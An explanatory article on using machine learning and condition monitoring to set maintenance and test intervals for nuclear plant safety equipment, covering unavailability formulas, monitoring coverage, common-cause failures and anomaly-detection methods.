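# Machine learning and maintenance intervals for nuclear safety equipment

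## How nuclear plants schedule maintenance of safety equipment

A nuclear power plant relies on safety-related equipment to shut the reactor down, keep it cooled or contain radioactivity in an accident. Much of this is standby equipment, such as emergency pumps and diesel generators, which sits idle until a test or an emergency. Idle equipment gives few outward signs of its condition, so plant staff test, calibrate and overhaul it at intervals, most of which engineers set long in advance. Research laboratories, vendors and regulators are now studying whether machine learning, software that finds patterns in data, could assess the equipment's condition well enough to set those intervals.

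National regulators decide how far a plant may go in that direction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects plants in the United States, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in Britain, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) in Canada.

### One pump and its calendar

One example of safety equipment is a pump in the emergency core cooling system of a pressurized water reactor, the most common type of reactor. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water, the pump has to start on an automatic signal and push water into the reactor. In the NRC's model license conditions for plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox, the accident analysis assumes that no water arrives from the pump until 35 seconds after the signal. The delay leaves time for a diesel generator to start first if the grid has also failed. The plant has two separate sets of pumps, pipes,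 valves and controls, known as trains, and either can supply all the cooling the reactor needs, so a single failure still leaves a working train.

The pump is idle for most of the year, but plant staff check it and its piping regularly. Every 12 hours they verify the position of the few valves that could disable both trains if set wrong. Every 31 days they check the other valves in the flow path and look for pockets of gas in the piping, since trapped gas can stop a pump from moving water properly. At intervals set by an engineering code, they run the pump and measure its head, the pressure it adds to the water, at one flow rate. The result must be close to the pump's original performance and at least as good as the accident analysts assumed. Every 18 months they send a real or simulated emergency signal to check that the pump starts automatically.

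If a check finds the pump unfit, the plant has a limited time to restore it. The limit is 72 hours for most components of a train and seven days for the low-pressure part. If the plant misses the deadline, operators have six hours to shut the reactor down.

*High Head Safety Injection Pumps and Valves (Monthly)*, a 1991 procedure from Point Beach Nuclear Plant, had operators unlock a valve in a test line, open it, record the flow and shut it again. They then stopped the pump and, standing next to it, noted any unusual noise or vibration as it coasted down. That last step is an early form of condition monitoring, which means judging the condition of equipment from measurements instead of from elapsed time.

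The schedule is much the same for auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators with water when the normal supply fails. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) for Westinghouse plants list a valve check every 31 days and an automatic start test every 18 months, and the NRC allows 72 hours to restore a failed train. Such tests have found faults. On March 3, 2013, for example, a steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pump failed its full-flow test, according to the plant's event report to the NRC.

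### Where the intervals come from

People speak of "the maintenance interval" of a pump, but a pump like this one has at least five, and different bodies set them.

A surveillance test is a periodic check, required by the plant's license, that safety equipment would work. The interval between tests is set in the technical specifications, the part of a US license that sets operating limits and required tests. Each reactor has its own specifications, and each vendor's design has a standard version, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*. The standard version lets a plant move many of its intervals into its own control program, subject to NRC rules. Under one plant's specifications in the NRC's files, staff may extend an interval by up to 25 percent to suit the schedule, but not repeatedly for convenience.

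Inservice testing is the periodic testing of pumps and valves under an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code that US regulations adopt. According to Power Magazine, between the 1960s and the 1980s many of its requirements were in a section of ASME's boiler code that was mainly about inspecting welds. A new committee then wrote a separate operation and maintenance code. *Guidelines for Inservice Testing at Nuclear Power Plants* (Hansing, 2025) gives the NRC staff's current guidance on the 2022 edition of that code. A single pump run can count as both a surveillance test and an inservice test because the technical specifications leave the timing of the head measurement to the code. This is probably why the two are so often confused. In *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, Iyengar (2026) called inservice testing "traditionally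 prescriptive" and reported that NRC researchers are looking for an alternative to quarterly tests of check valves, which let water flow in only one direction.

To calibrate an instrument such as a pressure sensor, a technician feeds it a known input, compares the reading and corrects any drift. Plants often do a quick functional test monthly and a full calibration at each refueling. According to NRC records, the 31-day test interval for one set of channels is based on plant experience with failures and drift, and technicians must record the values before and after any adjustment. Anyone who wants a longer interval will need these records because they show how fast each instrument drifts.

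In an overhaul, workers open the machine and replace worn parts. Plants usually start with the manufacturer's recommended interval and adjust it from experience. One inspection plan in the NRC's files bases pump disassembly on the pumps' past performance, trends in their test results and parts that age, such as O-rings. Many plants also start from industry templates. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund, keeps a Preventive Maintenance Basis Database that lists the tasks for each major type of component, a recommended interval and the technical reasons for it. The project began in the late 1990s, according to a 2007 paper by Worledge, Hinchcliffe and colleagues. EPRI expects each plant to combine the templates with its own operating experience.

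The fifth interval is a replacement date. Seals, cable insulation and some electronics age even when they aren't used. Manufacturers and test laboratories artificially age samples with heat and radiation, expose them to accident conditions, and derive a qualified life from the results. The plant replaces the part by the end of that life, even if it still appears to be in good condition. Condition monitoring helps least with this interval, because a seal that works perfectly in a cool, dry room can still fail in hot steam during an accident.

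The stated reasons for many of these numbers are modest. The 25 percent allowance rests on judgment, and the NRC considers the 12-hour valve check "reasonable" in view of the plant's other controls. It supports the 31-day gas check by noting that gas gathers gradually, and for some instrument checks it cites "industry accepted practice". Older documents in the NRC's archive contain less justification. Engineers at one plant based the test interval of an emergency cooling water pump on "good engineering judgement and system redundancy". At another, they wrote only that monthly testing "will be sufficient" for the emergency feedwater pumps.

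This kind of judgment tends to be cautious, because the engineers who chose the first intervals had few failures to learn from and a missed fault would have been far worse than an unnecessary test. The intervals are not necessarily too short. But if an interval was based on judgment, a plant that wants to lengthen it has no original calculation to repeat with better data and has to supply the reasoning itself.

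The 18-month start test has a firmer basis that has little to do with wear. Staff need shutdown conditions to perform it, and an emergency signal at full power could upset the plant. Better knowledge of the pump could justify postponing such a test to a later refueling outage, but hardly to a date between outages.

### What fixed intervals cost

Maintenance staff classify their work by what triggers it. Corrective maintenance follows a failure or a discovered defect. Preventive maintenance is done before a failure, traditionally on a calendar schedule. Condition-based maintenance is scheduled from measurements of the equipment's present state, and predictive maintenance from a forecast of how that state will develop. Usage varies. *Data Architecture and Analytics Requirements for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (Agarwal, Joe and colleagues, 2022) reserves "preventive"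 for calendar-based work and treats "condition-based" and "predictive" as synonyms. It reports that nuclear plants have relied on calendar-based work and on repairs after failure, which kept output high but raised operating costs, a problem for older reactors in today's energy market.

Work scheduled at fixed intervals has to be done whatever condition the equipment is in. *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the NRC, identifies this as a main weakness of traditional inservice testing. Part of the cost is the labor of engineers and technicians, who have to plan, perform and track each test and report the result. Tests that have to wait for an outage can lengthen it, and the plant sells no electricity during an outage. Some of the equipment is in radioactive areas, so each visit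 there adds to the workers' radiation dose.

Fixed intervals carry safety risks too. While technicians have a pump in pieces, the plant has one available train instead of two. The work can also introduce faults. At Point Beach, operators had to unlock and open a valve to test the pump, and any such step could leave a valve in the wrong position. The NRC warns that certain misaligned valves could disable both trains at once, and cites a 1987 notice about misalignment that had degraded emergency cooling. Maintenance can also trap gas in the pipes, and workers can leave debris in the containment building. One plant's checklist, on file at the NRC, includes a search of the building for "rags, trash, clothing" that could wash into the sump and block the pumps' suction.

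So there are both safety and financial arguments for doing less of this work, but a hidden fault can then go undiscovered for longer.

### Letting condition set the date

The proposal is to schedule the work based on measurements of the equipment's condition. Sensors record a pump's vibration, temperature, pressure and motor current. A model learns from past records how these readings vary together when the pump is healthy, then flags readings that depart from that pattern, which is called anomaly detection. Engineers can postpone the next overhaul or test while the readings stay normal, and bring it forward if they start to deviate.

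A machine-learning model is essentially a formula with many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes those numbers on past examples, called the training data, until the formula closely reproduces them, and engineers then apply it to new readings. Agarwal and colleagues used data from the Salem plant in New Jersey, where a computer stores readings from the circulating water pumps once a minute, including river temperature, motor current and bearing temperatures. A model could use such records to estimate how warm a bearing should be for a given river temperature and load. The difference between the measured temperature and the estimate is called the residual, and it should stay near zero while the pump is healthy. Godbole and colleagues describe this comparison as the core of the method.

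Salem's circulating water pumps are not safety-related and run during normal power production, so they generate data continuously. An emergency pump is normally on standby and generates most of its useful data when someone runs it. Training data are therefore scarcest for the standby equipment whose maintenance intervals matter most to safety.

Machine learning is only one way to monitor the condition of equipment. Iyengar includes everything from simple alarm thresholds to digital twins, which are computer models of a machine updated with live data. Condition monitoring also doesn't depend on recent AI. EPRI Journal's *EPRI Quick Guides Drive Smarter Maintenance in Nuclear Plants* (2018) describes short guides to the sensors and analysis that can reduce scheduled manual tasks on common pumps and motors. In its guide to one type of horizontal pump, EPRI lists 27 places where the pump can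 fail and assesses how well sensors can detect trouble in them. Starting with this assessment is sensible because a model can only find a fault that leaves some trace in its data.

Following an executive order of September 29, 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its publications, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. Some of its pages still use the old term. Both terms refer to the same systems, and the new one does not imply abilities beyond those of humans.

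To judge whether a changed interval is safe, analysts use a different kind of model, called a probabilistic risk assessment. It combines the failure probabilities of a plant's equipment into an estimate of the core damage frequency, the yearly chance of an accident that damages the reactor core. Analysts list the events that could start such an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power, work out which combinations of failures would lead to damage after each event, and add up the results. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in every 100 attempts to start. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If one misaligned valve can disable both, they may fail together much more often, so analysts put a good deal of effort into studying shared causes of failure.

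In the Babcock & Wilcox specifications, the NRC bases the seven days allowed for repairing a low-pressure injection train partly on a probabilistic analysis. A longer repair time adds risk because it leaves the plant with reduced backup for longer, but it also avoids some unnecessary shutdowns, which carry their own risks. The analysts concluded that the longer allowance lowered the plant's overall risk.

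## How an interval affects the chance that standby equipment fails

The failure probabilities in a probabilistic risk assessment depend partly on how often staff test the equipment. For a standby pump, the relevant probability is its unavailability, which is the chance that it would not work if it were needed in an emergency at a random moment. A short formula relates unavailability to the test interval. Analysts can also use it to calculate how good monitoring must be for a plant to lengthen the interval without making the pump less reliable.

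### The best interval for a test

Many faults in an idle pump stay hidden until someone tries to start it. Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate of L per hour, staff test the pump every T hours, and each test takes it out of service for s hours. Right after a successful test the chance of a hidden fault is zero. It grows by about L every hour and reaches LT just before the next test, so the average is LT/2. The test itself adds s/T, because the pump can't respond for s hours out of every T. Together:

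mean unavailability ≈ LT/2 + s/T

A longer interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest where the two effects cancel, which happens when L/2 = s/T². Solving for T gives:

best interval = √(2s/L)

The two terms are equal at that interval. A pump might have L = 0.000001 per hour, or about one failure in 114 years, and s = 2 hours. Its best interval is then √4,000,000 = 2,000 hours, a little under three months.

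| Test interval | Hidden faults (LT/2) | Time under test (s/T) | Mean unavailability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.00200 |
| 3 months | 0.00110 | 0.00091 | 0.00201 |
| 6 months | 0.00219 | 0.00046 | 0.00265 |
| 12 months | 0.00438 | 0.00023 | 0.00461 |
| 18 months | 0.00657 | 0.00015 | 0.00672 |

Monthly tests would give about 0.0031, which is worse than testing every six months.

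Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981) derived this formula for the NRC in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*. They found that it stays within 10 percent of the exact answer when LT and s/T are both below 0.05. Their tables also show that the interval need not be precise. For a component that fails once in 10,000 hours on average and takes 10 hours to test, the best interval is 447 hours, but anything from 287 to 697 hours keeps unavailability within 10 percent of the minimum. In another example, the failure rate was uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. The best interval could therefore be anywhere from 894 to 2,828 hours, which still ruled out testing once a year.

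Lofgren and colleagues suggested that a plant might accept a new interval if it raised unavailability by no more than, say, 30 percent and had no other harmful effects. For the illustrative pump, a six-month interval would slightly exceed that limit, with unavailability 32 percent above the minimum.

The test time s should be checked as carefully as the failure rate. If operators can switch a pump out of test mode when an emergency starts, the pump is unavailable only when that attempt fails, so s should be multiplied by the probability of failure. If that probability is one in ten, the illustrative pump has an effective s of 0.2 hours and a best interval of about 630 hours. A plant that wants to test less often because tests take the pump out of service should first check whether operators can switch it back during a test.

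Interest in such calculations spread as more plants acquired risk models. IAEA's *Risk Based Optimization of Technical Specifications for Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (1993) describes a growing number of countries using them to optimize plant operation, and calls test intervals relatively simple to model. The answers depend on the inputs, though. In the Swedish study *Risk Based Test Interval and Maintenance Optimisation*, they were fairly stable overall but differed significantly when the analysts modeled an alternative configuration. The study also warns that the method assumes unavailability depends on the length of the interval. That is true of a seal that slowly dries out, but not of a part that breaks from the stress of starting, which is no more likely to fail after six idle months than after three.

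An interval that is best for one pump may not be best for the plant. Small increases in the unavailability of many components can add up, so analysts have to run all the new values through the plant's risk model together.

### Failures that tests and maintenance cause

The formula assumes that a test finds every fault and does no damage. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drops both assumptions and adds repair time and a constant term for defects that the test can't reveal. In the worked example, a component fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and staff test it after every 1,000 hours on standby. The test takes 25 hours, and one test in 100 leads to a 60-hour repair. Mean unavailability is about 0.07, and a 2 percent chance of an undetectable defect raises it to 0.087. The constant term doesn't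 affect the best interval, because testing more often doesn't reveal these defects.

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body, runs a database of common-cause failures, in which one cause disables or degrades two or more similar components. NEA's *Provision Against Common-cause Failures by Improving Testing* (2022) examines 59 events in which routine tests could not have revealed the fault. It does not attribute any of them to an interval that was too long. Usually, the test did not cover the right conditions or the procedure was poor. The result shows that changing the interval would not expose some serious faults. It does not show that long intervals are harmless, because the report selected events in which the tests were inadequate.

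Maintenance work can also cause harm. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992) compares the risk that a test detects with the risk it causes. The paper concentrates on two harms, which are tests upsetting the plant and tripping the reactor, and tests wearing out the equipment. Both harms grow with the number of tests, so both favor longer intervals. The paper applies its method to main steam isolation valves, turbine overspeed protection and emergency diesel generators at boiling water reactors.

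Changing the interval may not reduce the time that equipment is disabled by human error. Suppose one test in 1,000 leaves a valve in the wrong position, and nobody notices until the next test. The pump is then disabled for 0.1 percent of the time, whatever the interval, because rarer tests mean fewer mistakes but each one lasts longer. Lofgren and colleagues noted that test-caused failures leave the best interval unchanged if their probability doesn't depend on the interval. For this kind of mistake, checking the valve after each test does more good than lengthening the interval. McWilliams and Martz, in *Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*, included four types of human error in their model, and Golay considers human errors typically the most important contribution.

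NEA's *Collection and Analysis of Common Cause Pre-Initiator Human Failure Events* (2025) covers mistakes that staff made before any accident began, such as leaving a valve misaligned or an instrument miscalibrated. Such mistakes were potentially behind 397 of the 1,709 common-cause events in the database (23 percent), and 64 of the 137 events in which every redundant component failed completely (47 percent). The report examines 51 of these complete failures in detail. Maintenance was involved in 22 and surveillance testing in 14. In one case, staff did not reopen the valves of an auxiliary feedwater system during testing after they had replaced its turbines. Eight of the 51 failures were discovered only when the plant needed the equipment.

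Other collections of events support the same conclusion. *Maintenance related events in nuclear power stations* counts 921 events from 2002 to 2013 in French, German, US and international databases. The European Clearinghouse, which analyzes operating experience for European regulators, found in a summary report on maintenance-related events that 57 percent had potential effects on a safety function. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, noted that specialists in human error had traditionally studied control room operators, although maintenance mistakes could already have disabled the equipment those operators relied on.

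Analysts can't use these counts alone to calculate the chance that a particular overhaul or test goes wrong, because they would also need the number of jobs that went well. A plant therefore can't use the counts to decide how much maintenance to cut.

### How much monitoring a longer interval needs

If sensors and a model monitor the pump between tests, they detect some fraction c of developing failures, called the coverage, in time to act. Only the missed failures stay hidden. These arise at a rate of (1 − c)L, so the first term of the formula becomes (1 − c)LT/2.

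If the plant stretches the interval by a factor k, that term becomes (1 − c)LkT/2. It is no larger than the original LT/2 only if (1 − c)k is at most 1, which means:

c ≥ 1 − 1/k

Doubling the interval therefore requires at least 50 percent coverage. Going from quarterly to yearly tests requires 75 percent, and going from quarterly tests to one every 18 months, a factor of six, requires 83 percent. The required coverage rises more slowly as the interval lengthens, but the consequences of falling short keep growing. If the plant moves to 18 months expecting 83 percent coverage and the true figure is 50 percent, hidden faults contribute three times as much unavailability as they did with quarterly tests. If the monitoring catches nothing, they contribute six times as much.

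The condition is slightly stricter than necessary to keep total unavailability from rising, because fewer tests also mean less time out of service. For the illustrative pump, 72 percent coverage would keep total unavailability unchanged after a move from quarterly to 18-month tests. False alarms can cancel this benefit. One false alarm a year that takes the pump out of service for eight hours adds 0.0009 to its unavailability, as much as a year of quarterly tests.

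Three assumptions sit behind the condition, and each can fail in practice.

Monitoring helps only if staff promptly repair the faults it finds, rather than leaving a failing pump until the next outage. A repair that takes the pump out of service for 72 hours barely matters here, since it adds less than 0.0001 to the mean unavailability.

The model's misses must also be independent. Missing a fault in one pump must not make the model more likely to miss one in the next, and the eventual test must find missed faults at least as easily as other faults. This is the weakest of the three assumptions when the pumps are identical and share a single model.

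Finally, the longer interval must not create new ways for the equipment to fail. Golay lists exercising the component and keeping the test team in practice among the benefits of testing. A valve that moves every three months may stick if it sits still for 18 months. If longer idleness raised the failure rate by half, doubling the interval would require 67 percent coverage instead of 50 percent.

The formula treats every hidden failure as one that develops gradually, but some components fail without warning, which limits how high c can be. If 30 percent of a pump's failures happen without warning, even a perfect detector catches only 70 percent of the total, too little to meet the strict condition for the 18-month interval. The correct value of c is therefore the share of developing faults that a vendor's software detects, multiplied by the share of all failures that develop slowly enough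 to detect. Both numbers are difficult to demonstrate for equipment that seldom fails.

### Why overhauls need a different calculation

Staff test a pump to find out whether it works and overhaul it to reverse the effects of age. *Risk and Economic Estimation of Inspection Policy for Periodically Tested Repairable Components* (Barroeta, 2005) assumes that a test or repair leaves a component "as old" as it was before and that an overhaul leaves it "as new". An overhaul therefore helps only if the component becomes more likely to fail as it ages, which the constant rate L used so far rules out.

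Engineers often use the Weibull model instead. It puts the chance that a component fails by age t at:

1 − exp(−(t/scale)^shape)

The scale is the age by which 63 percent of such components would have failed. A shape of 1 means the failure rate is constant, and a shape above 1 means it rises with age, as it does when parts wear out.

Suppose a component has a shape of 2.5 and a scale of 15 years, values chosen for illustration. The chance of a failure within a cycle is about 10 percent with an overhaul every six years and about 19 percent with one every eight years, so a third more time nearly doubles the risk. Part of the increase comes from the longer cycle, so it is fairer to compare the schedules over 24 years, which is four six-year cycles or three eight-year cycles. If staff repair each failure without renewing the rest of the machine, the six-year schedule leads to 0.40 failures on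 average and the eight-year schedule to 0.62. The longer schedule therefore has one fewer overhaul and about 54 percent more failures. Monitoring would have to prevent roughly 35 percent of the failures on the longer schedule to make up the difference.

With a shape of 1, a component that has gone eight years without an overhaul is no more likely to fail next month than one that staff rebuilt yesterday. Overhauling it brings no benefit, but it costs money, takes the component out of service and risks a mistake. With a shape below 1, the component is most likely to fail just after the work. *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes cases from the 1980s that fit this pattern, in which equipment that had been running well broke down soon after staff replaced worn gaskets or lubricated rotating machinery.

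The shape therefore matters most in this calculation, but it is hard to estimate. A plant that has always overhauled its pumps every six years has no record of how they behave in the seventh and eighth years after an overhaul. It has to extrapolate, use data from plants with longer intervals, or examine the worn parts at each overhaul to see how much life they had left.

Test and overhaul intervals also interact, because their effects on unavailability multiply. In the illustrative Weibull case, the failure rate is 54 percent higher at eight years than at six. If a plant postponed the overhaul from six years to eight and doubled the test interval, its unavailability from hidden faults at the end of the cycle would be about three times what it was at the end of the old cycle.

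### When redundant pumps fail together

Suppose the plant's other train has a pump identical to the illustrative one, their faults are independent, and staff test both every three months. If staff test the pumps one after the other, hidden faults disable both at once for about 1.6 millionths of the time. If they test the second pump midway between tests of the first, the figure drops to about 1.0 millionth. Golay derives these two averages as (LT)²/3 and 5(LT)²/24. Staggering the tests helps because the two pumps never reach the end of their untested periods together.

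A shared fault is much more likely to disable both pumps than two independent faults are. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 5 percent of a pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other pump, such as the wrong grease or a miscalibrated pressure switch. The chance that both are down from a shared fault is then 5 percent of LT/2, or about 55 millionths, more than 30 times the figure for independent faults. Staggered tests halve this chance, provided that staff who find a fault in one pump immediately check the other.

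Common-cause failures are rare enough that countries have to pool their records to study them. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, report 2,197 events in the NEA's database, of which 173 were complete failures, meaning that every component in a redundant group failed. Pumps account for 48 of the complete failures and diesel generators for 36. Based on the observation times in the database, a group of pumps failed completely about once per 840 years of operation, and a group of diesels about once per 200 years. These are averages over many designs and several decades, so they don't predict the rate at a particular plant.

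A monitoring model can itself become a shared cause of failure. Suppose the plant moves both pumps from quarterly to 18-month tests and its model has the required 83 percent coverage. If the 17 percent of failures that the model misses include all the shared ones, perhaps because the wrong grease leaves no trace in the sensor data, those faults now stay hidden six times as long. The chance that both pumps are down from a shared fault rises from about 55 millionths to about 330 millionths, even though each pump's own unavailability would still look acceptable. A faulty software update or a broken data link could do similar harm by lowering the coverage of every train on the same day.

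Plants already have a similar problem with staff and procedures. Chatri and colleagues point out that all the components in a redundant group share one maintenance procedure, often carried out by the same staff, and suggest varying the staff as a defense. A deficient procedure was the sole or main root cause of 39 of the 51 complete failures in the NEA study, and six events affected more than one reactor because the units used the same procedure. The equivalent defense for monitoring would be to use a different model for each train. This would help less than it seems to if the models learned from the same sensors and past failures, because none of them could learn to recognize a fault missing from those records.

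A simpler precaution is to lengthen the interval on one train first and keep testing the other every three months. If a quarterly test uncovers a shared fault, staff inspect both pumps, so the chance of losing both to such a fault stays at about 55 in a million even if the model misses it. The same precaution applies to software updates and new alarm settings. NEA's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* page summarizes 53 events that show how modifications, replacements and changed settings can introduce common-cause failures.

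Once the plant has enough experience to extend the second train's interval, it can offset the two 18-month tests by nine months. The chance of losing both pumps to a shared fault that the model misses then falls from 330 to about 160 millionths, still three times the original figure. The benefit of staggering also depends on the quality of the remaining tests, because a fault that neither the model nor the test can reveal stays in both trains whatever the test dates.

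## Finding early signs of failure in sensor data

A plant needs monitoring with at least 50 percent coverage to test a standby pump half as often without adding to its hidden faults. Monitoring software uses a model of healthy behavior to estimate what each sensor reading should be. A statistical test then checks whether the residual, the difference between the actual and estimated readings, is too large to be ordinary noise. If it is, the software raises an alarm and engineers diagnose the cause.

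A fault can be missed at any step. Suppose 90 percent of slow faults leave a trace in the readings, the test detects 90 percent of those, and engineers correctly diagnose 90 percent of the resulting alarms. The plant then catches 73 percent of slow faults, just short of the 75 percent it would need to test yearly instead of quarterly.

Sensor readings need cleaning before a model can use them. In *Continuous Online Monitoring for Process Anomaly Detection and Predictive Maintenance*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, Farber and Agarwal (2024) report having to handle missing values, sensors that drifted or stuck at a constant value, and readings that jumped when a technician recalibrated the instrument. A change in one part of a plant also takes time to reach sensors elsewhere. Their software removes outliers too, which makes sense when preparing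 examples of healthy behavior, but the same filter could erase the first brief sign of a fault in live data.

### Comparing a machine with its healthy past

One way to model healthy behavior is to store many sets of readings from times when the machine was working well, then find the stored sets that most resemble the current one. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Curtiss-Wright developed such a program in the late 1980s and proved its usefulness with Argonne National Laboratory at an experimental reactor, but computers were then too slow to run it across whole fleets.

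Kernel regression is a common version. It gives each stored state a weight that depends on its distance d from the current readings, then averages the stored states using those weights:

weight of state i = exp(−dᵢ² / 2h²)

estimate = sum of (weight × stored state) / sum of weights

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the current and stored readings. The constant h sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. Increasing h shifts the estimate from using only the closest matches to blending many states together.

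Suppose three thermometers on a machine always agree when it is healthy, and the model has stored three states, in which all the thermometers read 40, 50 and 60 °C respectively. With h set to 10 °C and all three thermometers at 50 °C, the estimate is 50 °C and every residual is zero. If one thermometer then develops a fault and reads 60 °C while the true temperature is still 50 °C, the readings move closer to the stored 60 °C state. The weight of that state increases, which raises the estimate for all three thermometers.

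| Thermometer | Reading | Estimate | Residual | Residual if the estimate ignores the thermometer's own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 °C | 53.1 °C | +6.9 °C | +10.0 °C |
| Each healthy one | 50 °C | 53.1 °C | −3.1 °C | −4.0 °C |

The 10-degree fault looks like a 7-degree fault, and two healthy thermometers appear to read low. *Unsupervised Process Anomaly Detection and Identification Using the Leave-One-Variable-Out Approach* (Farber and Al Rashdan, 2025) discusses this problem, known as smearing. Its model estimates each sensor's reading from all the other sensors, using linear regression instead of kernel weights. As the last column of the table shows, leaving out the sensor's own reading restores the full size of the fault but doesn't stop the smearing. The paper therefore adds a step that adjusts suspect readings until the whole set looks normal again. In the example, changing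 the faulty thermometer's reading to 50 °C removes every residual, while changing the reading of either healthy one does not.

Kernel regression also can't estimate values outside the range of its stored states, because each estimate is an average of them. If a heat wave took all three thermometers to 70 °C, the estimate would stay near 60 °C and a healthy machine would show residuals of about 10 °C. The stored states therefore have to cover every season and load at which the machine runs.

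### Compressing the readings

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the readings into a smaller set of numbers, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the readings from them. Compression works because healthy readings depend on each other. If a pump's flow, pressure, current and bearing temperature all follow from its load and the water temperature, two numbers are enough to rebuild all four. A worn bearing runs hotter than a healthy one would at the same load and water temperature, so the rebuilt temperature does not match the measured one.

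The usual measure of the mismatch is the mean squared error:

reconstruction error = (1/N) × sum of (reading − rebuilt reading)²

The computer adjusts the network until this error is small for healthy data. A much larger error on new data suggests something has changed. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method, works similarly but can only represent straight-line relationships.

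The designer has to choose how many numbers the middle of the network holds. With too many, the network can copy faulty readings as accurately as healthy ones, and with too few, it rebuilds even healthy readings badly. Farber and Al Rashdan compared their own model, which avoids this choice, with an autoencoder, PCA and another method. Their model generally did better on artificial data from simulated springs and weights, but the others did better on data from a laboratory water loop with a real pump and valves. The other methods had the advantage of the best possible setting in each case. A plant could not count on finding that setting, because it would have few or no known faults to tune against.

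A single error score can also hide a fault. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) warns that the reconstruction error during an abnormal event may fall within its normal range, because nuclear measurements are uncertain. It adds that finding the root cause from the score alone is hard without an expert. Averaging makes faults even harder to detect, because if one reading out of 50 is wrong, the other 49 dilute its contribution to the score.

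### Checking readings against physics

PRO-AID, a program from Argonne National Laboratory, replaces most of the learning with equations. Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, explain the method. In steady operation, the water entering a section of pipework must equal the water leaving it, and the pressure lost along the way depends on the flow w. These rules give two residuals:

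mass residual = total flow in − total flow out

pressure residual = (inlet pressure − outlet pressure) − (a₀ + a₁w + a₂w²)

The software finds the constants a₀, a₁ and a₂ by fitting them to past plant data, so engineers don't need the manufacturer's design figures.

Older plants have few sensors, so the method also calculates some of the missing readings. If two pipes join, and one of them and the combined pipe have flow meters, subtraction gives the flow in the other pipe. Nguyen and colleagues call the result a virtual sensor. It is correct only if both meters work and nothing leaks, so the software has to track those conditions. The method can calculate flows and temperatures but not pressures, because the pressure loss is too large to ignore and varies with the flow.

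Each fault disturbs a particular set of residuals, so the software can infer the fault from the residuals. Suppose both residuals above are far from zero, and the pressure equation uses the outlet flow meter. A faulty outlet meter would explain both. A faulty inlet meter would disturb only the mass residual and a partial blockage only the pressure residual, so both faults would have to be present to produce the same pattern. If each fault has a 1 percent chance of being present, the faulty outlet meter is about 100 times as likely as the pair. PRO-AID does this calculation for a whole system using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link.

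Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on live data from a plant's high-pressure feedwater system. Shortly after a startup, the method detected abnormal behavior and traced it to two feedwater heaters. Nobody had told the researchers about a fault, and the plant's operator later confirmed the diagnosis. This is a good result, but it is only one event. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a second application, to equipment that purifies liquid sodium, and uses it for a mock regulatory review. The software compares the readings with a calibrated physical model and ranks the possible faults in components and sensors by likelihood.

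Researchers disagree about whether physical models are worth the effort. Nguyen and colleagues argue that purely data-driven models give more false detections when operating conditions change, and that engineers struggle to check their reasoning. Farber and Al Rashdan reply that physical models take a lot of work, much of it spent on equipment that will never have an anomaly in decades of operation. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different jobs. Data-driven models take less work when the goal is to monitor a whole plant. The work of building a physical model is easier to justify for a few safety pumps whose test intervals a plant wants to change, and an explanation that engineers can check is more valuable there.

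Some diagnoses start by determining whether the machine or the sensor has failed. In *Separating Sensor Anomalies From Process Anomalies in Data-Driven Anomaly Detection*, Larosa, Farber and colleagues train two models on different groups of sensors and use a statistical test on the models' outputs to tell the two cases apart. The distinction matters for maintenance because a faulty thermometer needs calibration, while a hot bearing may need an overhaul.

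### Deciding when to raise an alarm

Residuals are never exactly zero, so the software needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. Farber and Al Rashdan square each residual, divide it by its usual variance and add up the results. They then set the threshold from a chosen false-alarm probability, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution.

Even a small chance of error per check can produce many false alarms. Suppose the software checks 1,000 signals once a minute, and each check on a healthy signal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising an alarm. That is 1.44 million checks a day, which would produce 144 false alarms on average if all the signals were healthy. If each alarm took an hour to investigate, the plant would need 18 people working eight-hour shifts to investigate them all. To average one false alarm a day, the chance per check would have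 to be 1 in 1.44 million.

Real faults are rare by comparison. At the NRC meeting in May 2026 where Iyengar spoke, the diagnostics company Metroscope estimated that a plant has about five performance-related faults a month. If there were also some 4,300 false alarms that month, about one alarm in 860 would be real, and engineers would soon stop checking them. Metroscope listed "alert noise" among the industry's common problems.

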